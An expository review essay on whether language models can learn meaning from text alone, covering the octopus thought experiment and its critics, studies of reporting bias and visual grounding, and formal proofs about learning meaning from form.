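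Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, made the point with colours. Suppose the octopus has overheard enough to place every colour word on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but has no idea what these qualities are. It then comes ashore, and A shows it what counts as light, dark, warm and so on. It can now pick out lavender things, although nobody has shown it lavender. Michael concluded that it had learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

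Bender partly accepted this. In the online chat at the 2020 conference, which Michael quotes, she wrote that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle combine it with the patterns in text and "get a long ways". The strict claim still holds, since the octopus could not have identified lavender without going ashore. But the part of meaning that text cannot teach may then be small, and the disagreement is then about how large the toehold has to be. Later researchers tried to answer that question with proofs about artificial languages.

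Sometimes the toehold may be in the text already. Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code. The line

assertEquals(f(3), 9)

records that the function *f* should return 9 when its input is 3. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Michael replied that this happens by itself. If a model has to predict what follows "assertEquals(f(3),", the way to do it well is usually to work out *f*(3). He added a caution, which is that programmers choose what to test, so a model might learn their habits along with the rules of Java and be unable to tell them apart. Experiments on models trained on programs have since examined a version of this case.

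The concession about unit tests weakens the argument considerably, because unit tests are also strings. A collection of text alone can therefore contain both an expression and what it means, whenever the thing meant can itself be written down. This is true of a program's output or the answer to a sum, but not of a physical object such as a coconut.

Bender and Koller make a second concession about labelled inference data sets such as MNLI. They exempt systems trained on these, arguing that the labels specify a semantic relation and so go beyond form. They allow that "tl;dr", which people write before a summary, might provide a similar signal. But ordinary prose is full of "therefore" and "in other words", which mark much the same relations, and it is hard to see why a label should count as more than form if "therefore" does not. Still, all these cues connect texts only with other texts, so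 this concession weakens their argument less than the one about Java does.

The third is about systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any sentences paired with their translations. Bender and Koller wrote that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as systems trained on paired sentences. In that case, Bender and Koller would infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. That is consistent, but it means that no success at translation could count against the claim that text cannot teach meaning. The claim then depends on the definition of meaning, and an apparent counterexample only shortens the list of things that require understanding. Michael warned both sides against "grand excuses" of this kind.

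### Would conversation expose the octopus?

The claim about conversation is easier to test, and Bender and Koller tested it on GPT-2. Given A's plea about the bear and the sticks, GPT-2 continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist is about to give advice. One of the five continuations recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another recommended placing the sticks over one's head. Given "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 produced seven, six, ten and five, and once produced text on another subject. Bender and Koller judged the sum to be beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

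That prediction failed almost at once. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had also learned only to predict text. As Michael recounts, the blogger Gwern Branwen found that it answered the arithmetic questions correctly and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael was not very impressed by the advice, which GPT-3 could have partly memorized from the National Park Service. He also thought a system that needed such careful prompting was hardly a helpful conversation partner.

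GPT-2's bad answers were weak evidence anyway, because it was trained to continue web pages, many of which contain jokes, fiction and mistakes. Michael called such tests "out-of-task" and applied the same objection to Ettinger's sentences about robins, much as Gubelmann and Handschuh did later. The octopus, by contrast, is trained on the same task it has to perform, replying as B would.

By late 2026, the leading models handle both prompts easily and also solve open problems in mathematics. But these models are no longer like the octopus, because they also learn from images paired with text, from people's ratings of their answers, and from tasks whose answers software can check, such as writing code that runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" broadly enough to cover models that process images and tool commands. *From Form(s) to Meaning*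 (Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes, 2024) notes that some opponents of the argument similarly argue that the training signal for at least some models goes beyond form.

Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data represent communicative intent, and they welcomed a proposal by Bisk and colleagues to gradually include more of the world in training. Their own examples included photographs and records of conversations that note whether each exchange succeeded. A rating of whether an answer did what the user wanted closely resembles such a note. Because 2026 models are trained on such data, their abilities are weak evidence of what text alone can teach, and the older GPT-3 is better evidence against the claim about conversation.

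No result could completely refute the claim that some test would expose the octopus, because a model that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one. Koller also seems to have cared about the claim more than Bender did. In the conference chat, according to Michael, Koller held that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had only form. Bender wrote that the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and that whether the octopus could fool A wasn't really the point.

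The story is also persuasive partly because the islanders' messages are so dull. An octopus that has overheard only trivia will know nothing about bears, but neither would a person who had learned about the world only through that cable, and many fluent English speakers couldn't improve a catapult. The text that trains a language model includes hunting manuals and engineering textbooks. Bender and Koller replied that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. Gulordava and colleagues' networks chose the right verb form in new nonsense sentences, so networks trained on text can generalise at least about grammar. Only experiments can show how far they can generalise about sticks and bears.

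### From the octopus to the parrot

Michael later told Quanta Magazine that he had been "eviscerating" the paper with a smile, but he ended his analysis by agreeing with its argument about the use of language models. A language model learns what encyclopaedias report, what people commonly believe and what schools teach. These overlap heavily with the facts, but nothing in its training singles out the facts, so people who want only true statements from it have to define and enforce that standard themselves.

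The argument reached a much wider public through a paper about risk. Timnit Gebru, then a researcher on AI ethics at Google, asked Bender whether anyone had written about the downsides of ever larger language models. Their exchange led to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which dealt largely with environmental harm, financial cost, and huge, poorly documented collections of training text that overrepresent dominant views. A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings together forms according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Readers still attribute an intent to its text, as A did with the octopus, so fluent text can mislead them even though nobody meant anything by it.

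This warning rests on much weaker assumptions than the octopus argument, because people could mistake a fluent guess for a considered statement even if a model had learned a great deal about meaning. But the phrase became a slogan in the larger quarrel. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India recalled in Quanta Magazine that the whole field seemed to organise itself for and against the paper.

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, Julian Michael, Sam Bowman and several colleagues surveyed language processing researchers on this and other disputes. One item stated that some generative model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand natural language in some non-trivial sense. 51 per cent of respondents agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. Agreement rose to 67 per cent when the model could also learn from images and other sensory data,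 so some respondents objected to training on text alone rather than to the idea that a machine could understand language. The item was worded broadly enough that people could agree with it while believing that no model of the time understood anything.

In 2023 Bender returned to Harnad's dictionary with a thought experiment. It asks whether someone who knows no Thai could learn to understand it given unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, if every book with pictures or text in another language were removed. People tend to propose tricks, such as looking for a Thai translation of a book they know well. Bender answered that every trick that works brings in information from outside the text. The history of decipherment supports her. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from ancient Crete and Greece, without any bilingual inscription, but he had the names of Cretan towns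 to start from, and the language turned out to be Greek. The thought experiment is less convincing when applied to machines, because nobody can hold the statistics of a whole library in mind, so nobody has a reliable intuition about what they would reveal.

Bender has kept this position. In March 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). She argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because we make sense of it, and that anyone who claims otherwise needs extraordinary evidence, including open data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but thought that people can judge it by questioning a system and seeing how deep its answers go. A judged the octopus in that way and was wrong, at least during small talk. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, groups language models with image and video generators as machines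 for producing "synthetic media". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and her coauthor Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it that year.

Part of Bender's case is out of date. In the slides for an April 2025 talk, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, she still describes language models as having only form for input. That was true of GPT-3, which she names, but by then it was not true of the leading chatbots. Another part of her case does not depend on the input being text. In one of her examples, a woman wondering whether to take an umbrella asks a man if it is raining, and he says yes. When she concludes that she should take the umbrella, he objects that he didn't say that. Knowledge of English is enough to learn from "yes" that it is raining, but whether he was also giving advice depends on what the two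 people are doing together, and a photograph of the rain would not settle it.

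## The claim that text-only training would hit a ceiling

Bender and Koller's argument was about what text can teach in principle. In *Experience Grounds Language*, published the same year, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made a claim that is easier to test. They expected that adding more training text would bring smaller and smaller gains. They accepted that text teaches a model a good deal about meaning, such as how words relate to each other and which sentences follow from which, but thought that models would have to perceive the world, act in it and deal with people to learn the rest.

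### Five world scopes

They sorted the experience a learner can draw on into five "world scopes", each of which includes the ones before it.

| World scope | What the learner has | Example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A limited collection of text, often annotated | "Orange" and "baseball" are both common nouns |
| 2. Internet | In the limit, everything people have written | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
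| 3. Perception | Images, sound and touch | Whether this car will fit through that tunnel |
| 4. Embodiment | The ability to act and observe what happens | Whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee |
| 5. Social | Dealings with other people | "BULL" on a fence is a warning about the other side |

In 2020 most language research was in the second scope. *Experience Grounds Language* argued that a model with endless video would still probably fail the frisbee question because it had never thrown anything. By the paper's criteria, a system that received images was still not in the third scope if it could succeed at its task without perception.

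Bisk and colleagues' main evidence for diminishing returns came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68 per cent. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained another 8 points but still got a quarter of the answers wrong. They concluded from these scores that the slope was quickly decreasing, which is true of the gain per added parameter. But the tenfold increase from 17 to 175 billion evidently raised the score at least as much as the one from 1.5 to 17 billion, so there was no sign of a ceiling on the logarithmic scale that researchers usually use for such curves.

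Bisk and colleagues also predicted that an ideal system with perception would generalise better than any text-only system could, and that the difference would show up on existing language tests. Both predictions could fail even if Bender and Koller were right, since a model might keep improving on every test without learning what its words mean. Bisk and colleagues did not entirely separate test performance from meaning, because they also wrote that meaning comes from people's use of words to communicate, a claim that no test score could refute.

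### What people leave unwritten

Physical common sense was an obvious place to look for a ceiling, because people rarely write that a house is bigger than the person walking into it. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, fine-tuned BERT to judge three kinds of pairing: objects with properties (boats require fuel), objects with actions (people drive boats), and actions with properties (something that people drive probably requires fuel). BERT was about as good as a person at pairing objects with actions, which texts often mention together. At pairing actions with properties, its average F1 score across actions was 0.36, compared with 0.65 for a person and 0.24 for random guessing.

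This gap is less certain than it looks. The human score comes from an expert's answers to only 50 examples, and when Forbes and colleagues pooled all the decisions instead of averaging over actions, the person scored 0.40 and BERT 0.37. They also found that BERT did no better on words common in text than on rare ones, and concluded that models would need new designs, not more data, to acquire this skill. But how often "drive" and "fuel" each appear matters less here than how often texts connect the two, so the finding is weak evidence about what more text would do.

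People tend not to state what their readers already know, so text overrepresents the unusual, which researchers call reporting bias. In Google Books, for example, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), whose title refers to Bender and Koller's story, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours. Of these objects, 198 have one typical colour, as carrots do. In Google Books, a colour word precedes the name of such an object 5.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20.3 per cent for things like shirts and cars, which can be any colour.

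Paik and colleagues then had RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT, another variant of BERT, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The models' answers correlated more strongly with the counts in Google Books (0.63) than with people's ratings (0.40 to 0.43). The researchers also trained a small network to predict colours from the frozen vectors of several models. Its predictions matched people's ratings better with vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, than with vectors from RoBERTa (0.64 against 0.55). They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

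A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models, also trained only on text. The table shows how often each model picked the right colour for the 198 single-colour objects.

| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in Google Books | | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 335 million | 42.9 |
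| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4 |
| GPT-3, four sizes | 350 million (estimate) | 19.7 |
| | 1.3 billion (estimate) | 32.3 |
| | 6.7 billion (estimate) | 53.5 |
| | 175 billion | 82.3 |
| PaLM, three sizes | 8 billion | 53.0 |
| | 62 billion | 73.2 |
| | 540 billion | 80.8 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 even had an advantage, because their scores use the best of ten prompts for each object, while the GPT-3 and PaLM models had one prompt with five worked examples. Without the examples, the largest PaLM scored only 53.0, so its knowledge was not always easy to bring out. Liu and colleagues examined ten of this model's errors, and only one was a clear mistake, in which it called a picnic basket red.

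On all 521 objects, the correlation between GPT-3's answers and people's ratings rose from 0.25 in the smallest model to 0.62 in the largest, while the correlation with the Google Books counts levelled off at about 0.56. Large models may have learned that a word like "most" signals a typical colour, or they may have remembered longer passages that mention the colour. Either way, the information was in the text, and a large enough model can find it even though reporting bias makes obvious facts rare in writing. Naming the colour of a carrot is a simple task, though, and does not show that a model knows how colours relate to one another.

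### Adding pictures

The prediction that perception would improve a model's language had some early support. The main obstacle was data, since there were only about 120 million tokens of text paired with images, less than 4 per cent of the amount in BERT's training text. Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Vokenization*, got round this by training a program on captioned photographs to match words with pictures. They then used it to assign one of 50,000 images to every token in English Wikipedia. The program takes the whole sentence into account, so even "angry" in "an angry cat lies on my leg" can get a suitable picture. A network the size of BERT-base learned to predict both words and pictures:

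training loss = loss on the hidden words + loss on the image assigned to each token

It averaged 82.1 on seven language tests, compared with 79.4 for the same network trained without images. With RoBERTa's training method, adding images raised the average from 77.6 to 80.6.

Some of the improvement may have come from text rather than images, because the matching program used the vectors of a fully trained BERT and the image labels could have passed on some of what that BERT had learned. When Tan and Bansal instead chose images by how often each word occurred in their captions, without using BERT, the average on four of the tests was 85.3, compared with 85.0 without any images and 88.0 with the full method. They took this as a sign that the image has to fit the context. That is plausible, but the result would be much the same if most of the benefit came from the fully trained BERT.

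Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021), in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, made a more direct comparison using pairs of BERT-sized models trained on the same text, one with the accompanying pictures and one without. One pair was trained on narrated cooking videos and the other on captioned photographs. On a test of physical common sense, with questions such as whether steel wool or a cotton ball would remove the gloss from furniture, pictures added 1.3 and 3.0 points with the most flexible probe. On the edge-probing tasks that concern meaning, the differences were around half a point. Training with pictures also did not improve how well the models' vectors for "knife" separated sharp knives from dull ones. Yun and colleagues attributed these results to the training methods and the narrow range of the videos, and did not conclude that grounding is unimportant.

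Pictures seem to help most when there is little text. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned images. Some models learned from the captions alone and some from both captions and images. Others received each image with a single word from its caption, so they couldn't learn from which words occur together. With very little data, these single-word models were better than the text-only ones at judging which words are related and at predicting features, such as that apples are edible. They were worse at parts of speech and at relations such as part to whole. With 50 million tokens of captions, the text-only models did as well or better on all of these tests.

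Combining images with full captions hardly improved on captions alone, and one method of combining them did much worse with full captions than with single words. *Language with Vision* (2022) likewise concludes that images substantially improve word vectors trained on small collections of text but are unnecessary for models trained on far more text than any person could encounter. Vision cannot be strictly necessary for people either, since Zhuang and colleagues cite evidence that adults blind from birth have rich knowledge of visual words. However, those adults can learn from their other senses and from other people, which text-only models cannot do.

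### Learning what "let alone" means

Children hear about a million sentences in their first three years, whereas language models typically train on tens of billions. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested 36 text-only models on four uncommon English phrases: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Some of the models were trained on a human-scale amount of text. Linguists call these phrases paired-focus constructions because they compare two things on a scale. For example, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift.

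After such a sentence, a model should prefer "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" to the same sentence with "harder". It could do so just by knowing about rocks, so the researchers also measured its preference after a version with "or". If *c* is the opening sentence, the preference is

preference(c) = log p(true continuation | c) − log p(false continuation | c)

and the model succeeds if its preference is stronger after "let alone" than after "or".

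Models with fewer than about 400 million parameters generally did no better than chance on the meaning of the phrases, however much text they were trained on, although they handled the grammar well. A few models with as few as 400 million parameters scored over 90 per cent on meaning. One of the best three was an encoder only slightly larger than BERT-large. During Pythia-12B's training, accuracy on grammar peaked early, while accuracy on meaning rose much later. Improvements in meaning tended to coincide with improvements in knowledge of physical relations (a correlation of 0.48).

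By the end of training, Pythia-12B also did well when "let alone" implied something contrary to common sense. After "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", it shifted towards the conclusion that tiny rocks are harder to lift. This is good evidence that it had learned something about the phrase itself from text alone.

None of the models trained on a human-scale amount of text did better than chance on meaning. This suggests that text alone is a very inefficient way to learn such phrases, though the models' small size may also have contributed to their failure. Across all 36 models, Scivetti and colleagues found a clear effect of the number of parameters, but no effect of the amount of text that they could separate from it. They point out that children learn language with a body, among other people and for a purpose, and suggest adding images or human feedback to such models.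 The results with captioned images suggest that adding images alone would not be enough, at least with the methods of 2023.

### How the forecast has fared

The forecast was too pessimistic about what models could learn to do from text. Within two years, models trained only on text were naming the colours of objects such as carrots and bananas about twice as accurately as the models on which Paik and colleagues had based their conclusion. GPT-3 also handled the arithmetic prompts and the prompt about a bear that GPT-2 had failed in Bender and Koller's tests. The original examples are no longer much use as tests, because the frisbee question has been online since 2020 and later models may well have been trained on it.

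The claim was nearly right as a prediction about what developers would do, since the leading models of 2026 no longer learn from text alone. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) counts human feedback and the use of software tools as grounding, because both tie a model's words to something outside them. It argues that a body is unnecessary for intelligence, and cites evidence that interaction with tools makes language models perform considerably better. If the paper is right, current models have gone well beyond the second world scope without a body.

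It is less clear how much these additions have taught models about language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence that models often answer questions about a picture without using the picture, and questions about a voice from the transcript. By the strict criterion of 2020, those successes do not count as perception. In the paper's own experiments, a robot controller followed its instructions in 97 per cent of trials when nothing else identified the task. In scenes whose layout indicated the task, it never followed an instruction that conflicted with the layout. A controller from another family followed such instructions in 28 per cent of the same trials, so how far a model ignores redundant information depends on its training.

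Supporters of the forecast can argue that nobody knows how far text alone would have gone by 2026, since the developers of the best models stopped training on text alone. Sceptics can answer that developers may have added images because customers want to ask about photographs. The evidence on images favours the sceptics, since in controlled comparisons adding them mostly improved language ability only slightly. There is no comparable evidence on feedback and interaction, which may matter more.

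Comparing today's best models with GPT-3 cannot settle the question, because they differ in size, text, images, feedback and practice with tools all at once. A clean test would compare one of today's models with a model given the same text and computing power but no images, feedback or practice with tools. Yun and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with models of about 110 to 125 million parameters, but it would be extremely expensive at the current scale. Text is also less independent of images and feedback than it was, since some of it now comes from chatbots that learned from both. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of spontaneous human speech in which words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common within two years of its release.

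## Proofs about what can be learned from text

Bender and Koller conceded that a system might learn what Java code means from unit tests such as `assertEquals(f(3), 9)`. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could learn from such tests under ideal conditions. Their learner has as much computing time as it needs and can request any test, so if it fails, the cause is not a weak network or poor training data.

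### Learning from assertions

An assertion, in this work, is a statement that two expressions have the same value in a given context, where the context is the text to the left and right. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of the expression *e* in the context κ, the learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and it receives

answer(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The answers never reveal the values themselves. The learner can find out that "2+6" equals "4+4", but nobody shows it eight objects.

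Such a learner cannot connect expressions to things outside language, so Merrill and colleagues set it an easier goal, which they called emulation. After a finite number of questions, the learner must give each expression a representation. A second program, which is allowed no questions, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value there. Emulation succeeds only if this decision is always right for every language in a given family, because the learner is not told which language it has been given.

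A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are strongly transparent, since "2+6" is 8 both by itself and in "2+6+4". Python is not, because the variable *x* can be 2 in one program and 5 in another.

Emulation is always possible for strongly transparent languages. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. The first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so they get the same number, while "2+5" gets the number of "7". The search always ends because every expression matches itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they are equal, and because their values never change with context,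 the result of one comparison holds in every context.

### A number the learner cannot find

The negative result uses a family of very short programs:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has an ordinary number such as 3 or 1,000 in place of *n*. *M* has one value throughout a language, possibly infinity, but the text never reveals it. The second program has to decide whether leq() equals True.

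Suppose the learner asks about *n* = 3, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. *M* may be infinite, in which case leq() is always true, or it may be 1,001, in which case leq() is false from *n* = 1,001 onwards. The learner has received the same answers in both languages, so its representations are the same, and the second program must give the same result for *n* = 1,001, which is wrong in one of the two languages. Asking about larger numbers does not help, because *M* could always be one more than the largest number tried.

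Xie and Alanwar describe this work as the formal version of Bender and Koller's argument. The proof is sound, but it does not really separate text from experience of the world. A learner that ran the programs would see only a series of "True" and could not distinguish 1,001 from infinity either. It would have finite evidence about infinitely many possibilities, a problem that only a learner able to look up *M* would avoid. The standard is also very strict, since a single error in any context counts as failure. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can learn all it needs about *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million.

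Merrill and colleagues acknowledged that they had proved nothing about natural languages, though they expected a similar result to hold. English has many expressions whose value varies with context, such as "she" and "the dog". The reference of words such as "that" can also depend on what the speaker is pointing at, a kind of context their framework leaves out. Writers may also disagree about which expressions are equal. If two expressions count as equal whenever at least one writer would equate them, even unlimited assertions do not determine which expressions really match.

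However, context dependence does not always make emulation impossible. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained networks on statements of logic such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T is true, F is false, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". They then used a probe to predict whether two new formulas had the same truth value, a task where guessing would score 50 per cent. With a network like GPT-2, the probe scored 98.8 per cent, and it scored 79.9 per cent when they changed the language so that an expression's value depended partly on the rest of the formula.

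A network may also fail to learn what is learnable in principle. Accuracy on the transparent language fell to chance when the training text lacked statements of the form *a* = *a*. With a network like RoBERTa, the same simple probe did no better than chance, and a more flexible probe reached only 63.8 per cent. Neither these experiments nor the theorems measure how far English is from a transparent language.

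### Entailment from sentence probabilities

Ordinary prose contains few explicit assertions of equality, but it contains many consecutive sentences. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, showed that such sequences could reveal whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every situation where the first is. An ideal language model is one that has learned exactly how probable every text is.

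In the simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose half of all speakers have one cat and half have two, and the language has only two sentences, "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". People with one cat can say only the first, while people with two cats are equally likely to say either. The table gives the probability of each pair of sentences.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
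|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have two cats | ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 |
| I have two cats | I have a cat | ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × ½ = 5/8 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 |

After "I have two cats", a speaker is exactly as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence. In the other direction, repetition is five times as likely. In general, for these speakers,

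x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

Everyone who has said *x* believes it and could say it again. They are as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x* only if all of them believe *y* too. If even one group believes *x* but not *y*, p(xy) is smaller than p(xx).

Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. The second model draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to:

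p(text | speaker's beliefs) ∝ exp( α · information − cost )

Here the information is what the listener learns, the cost might be the length of the text, and α sets how much information matters. If "end" means that the speaker stops, the test becomes

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping there. The right side makes the same comparison after *y*, where adding *y* again tells the listener nothing new. If the two sides are equal, *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself, so *x* must imply *y*.

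A third, more general theorem shows that a relation such as entailment can be recovered from text probabilities if any two rival accounts of it would give some text different probabilities. This seems a safe assumption about people, but the proof provides no method for recovering the relation, and there may be no computable one.

The theorems are good evidence that text contains some information about meaning, because speakers who know about the world leave traces of that knowledge in what they choose to write. They are much weaker evidence that this information can be learned from counts. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing four-word sentences by their frequencies would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A neural network can estimate the probability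 of sentences it has never seen, but the test requires accurate probabilities for a sentence said twice in a row, and training does little to make those estimates accurate.

### The test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with existing collections of sentence pairs such as MNLI. They wrote it as a score:

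score(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

In theory, the score is about 0 when sentence *x* entails sentence *y* and higher when it does not. They also reported an erratum to the 2022 theorem that allows for false positives, since the score can also be 0 when *y* nearly contradicts *x*.

On the general collections, the score separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, but in the opposite direction, with higher scores for entailed pairs. Models that predicted text better showed this reversal more strongly. On artificial sentences where entailment depended on "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.

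The likely reason is that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. In books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. About 44 per cent of the real examples were repetitions, such as a reviewer's complaint that the fruit in a beer was "Not an orange- a lemon", and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. Allowing for speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something did not explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues thought explanations might account for it, because people often give the details first and then state what follows from them.

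The models' probabilities evidently carry some information about entailment, but this does not confirm the theorem, which predicted a relationship in the opposite direction. A learner with only text would not know which direction to use, and the researchers found out from labelled pairs. Shared words may also explain part of the result, since entailed pairs in MNLI tend to have more words in common and the baseline used only sentence length.

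### Can a language model learn "every"?

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, reached the far more pessimistic conclusion that no language model can learn the full meaning of "every" or of entailment. They describe situations as possibly infinite lists of sentences such as "object 1 is blue" and "object 3 is not blue". They count a model as having learned "every" if, after finite training, it gives a probability above some fixed threshold to all lists in which everything is blue, and to no others.

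The first proof relies on the fact that models calculate the probability of a long text by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. If each item has a probability of 0.99, a list of 100 items has a probability of 0.37 and a list of 1,000 has a probability of 0.00004. However low the threshold is, the probability of a long enough list falls below it, even if everything in the list is blue. The second proof assumes that the model initially rates all rules as equally plausible. After a thousand blue objects, it still rates "everything is blue" as no more plausible than "the first thousand things are blue".

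Asher and colleagues generalised this with the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite strings by complexity. A model can learn a property only if a finite stretch at the start of the string is always enough to determine whether the property holds. "The first object is blue" meets this condition, but "every object is blue" does not. Entailment doesn't meet it either, because it concerns every possible situation.

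Neither proof convincingly establishes a limit on understanding. A product of many probabilities need not approach zero, since 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on stays above 0.89. More importantly, a model can give a long list a tiny probability and still correctly answer a question about it, such as whether everything in it is blue. The second proof excludes any preference for simple rules, but a person without that preference could not learn "every" from finite experience either.

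The accompanying tests were small. BERT-large, fine-tuned to answer questions, answered yes to all five trick questions, such as whether everything is blue when the car is blue and the house is red. RoBERTa-large detected the odd object in only 4 of 53 lists, and never when the list had five or more objects. Both models were right whenever the correct answer was yes, so they may have been biased towards yes. The theorem cannot explain a failure with only two objects, because it concerns endless lists.

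### Recovering what one speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turned from relations between sentences to communicative intent. In their model, a speaker in a context *C* wants to convey a meaning *M* and produces an utterance *U*. The context includes everything except the current utterance, such as who is speaking, what they can see and what they said earlier. A listener normally has both *U* and *C*, whereas the system in the theorem has only *U*. Its uncertainty about the meaning has two parts:

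H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the ambiguity that remains for someone who knows the context. This ambiguity is usually small. The second part is the information the context adds to the words. Suppose "the dog bites" leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty about what the writer wants, and seeing it on a gate removes all of that uncertainty. Then the first part is 0 bits and the second is 1.5 bits.

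Now suppose that a decoder guesses the meaning from any representation of the utterance, such as a network's vectors, and is right with probability *p*. If there are |M| possible meanings, Theorem 1 states that

p ≤ 1 − ( H(M | U) − H₂(p) ) / log( |M| − 1 )

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The proof uses a standard result, Fano's inequality. Someone who knows the guess still needs to find out whether it is right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average at most. When it is wrong, they also need to know which of the other |M| − 1 meanings is correct, which takes at most log(|M| − 1) bits. Together these must cover all the uncertainty that the utterance left:

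H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) · log( |M| − 1 )

Rearranging this gives the theorem. It applies to every network, no matter how much text the network was trained on, because processing an utterance cannot add information about its meaning. Pimentel and colleagues use the same reasoning in their argument about probes.

With five possible meanings, log₂(5 − 1) is 2. If the uncertainty is 1.5 bits, one finds the limit on *p* by trying values until the right side of the inequality equals 1.5, because *p* can't be isolated algebraically.

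| Accuracy *p* | H₂(p) | 2 × (1 − p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.77 |
| 0.694 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

An accuracy of 80 per cent is impossible because it would account for only 1.12 of the 1.5 bits. The limit is about 69 per cent.

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the bound on artificial languages with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 utterances. Some utterances had a fixed meaning, and the meaning of others depended on the context. Small networks trained to recover the meaning from the utterance alone stayed below the bound in all six languages, as the proof guarantees.

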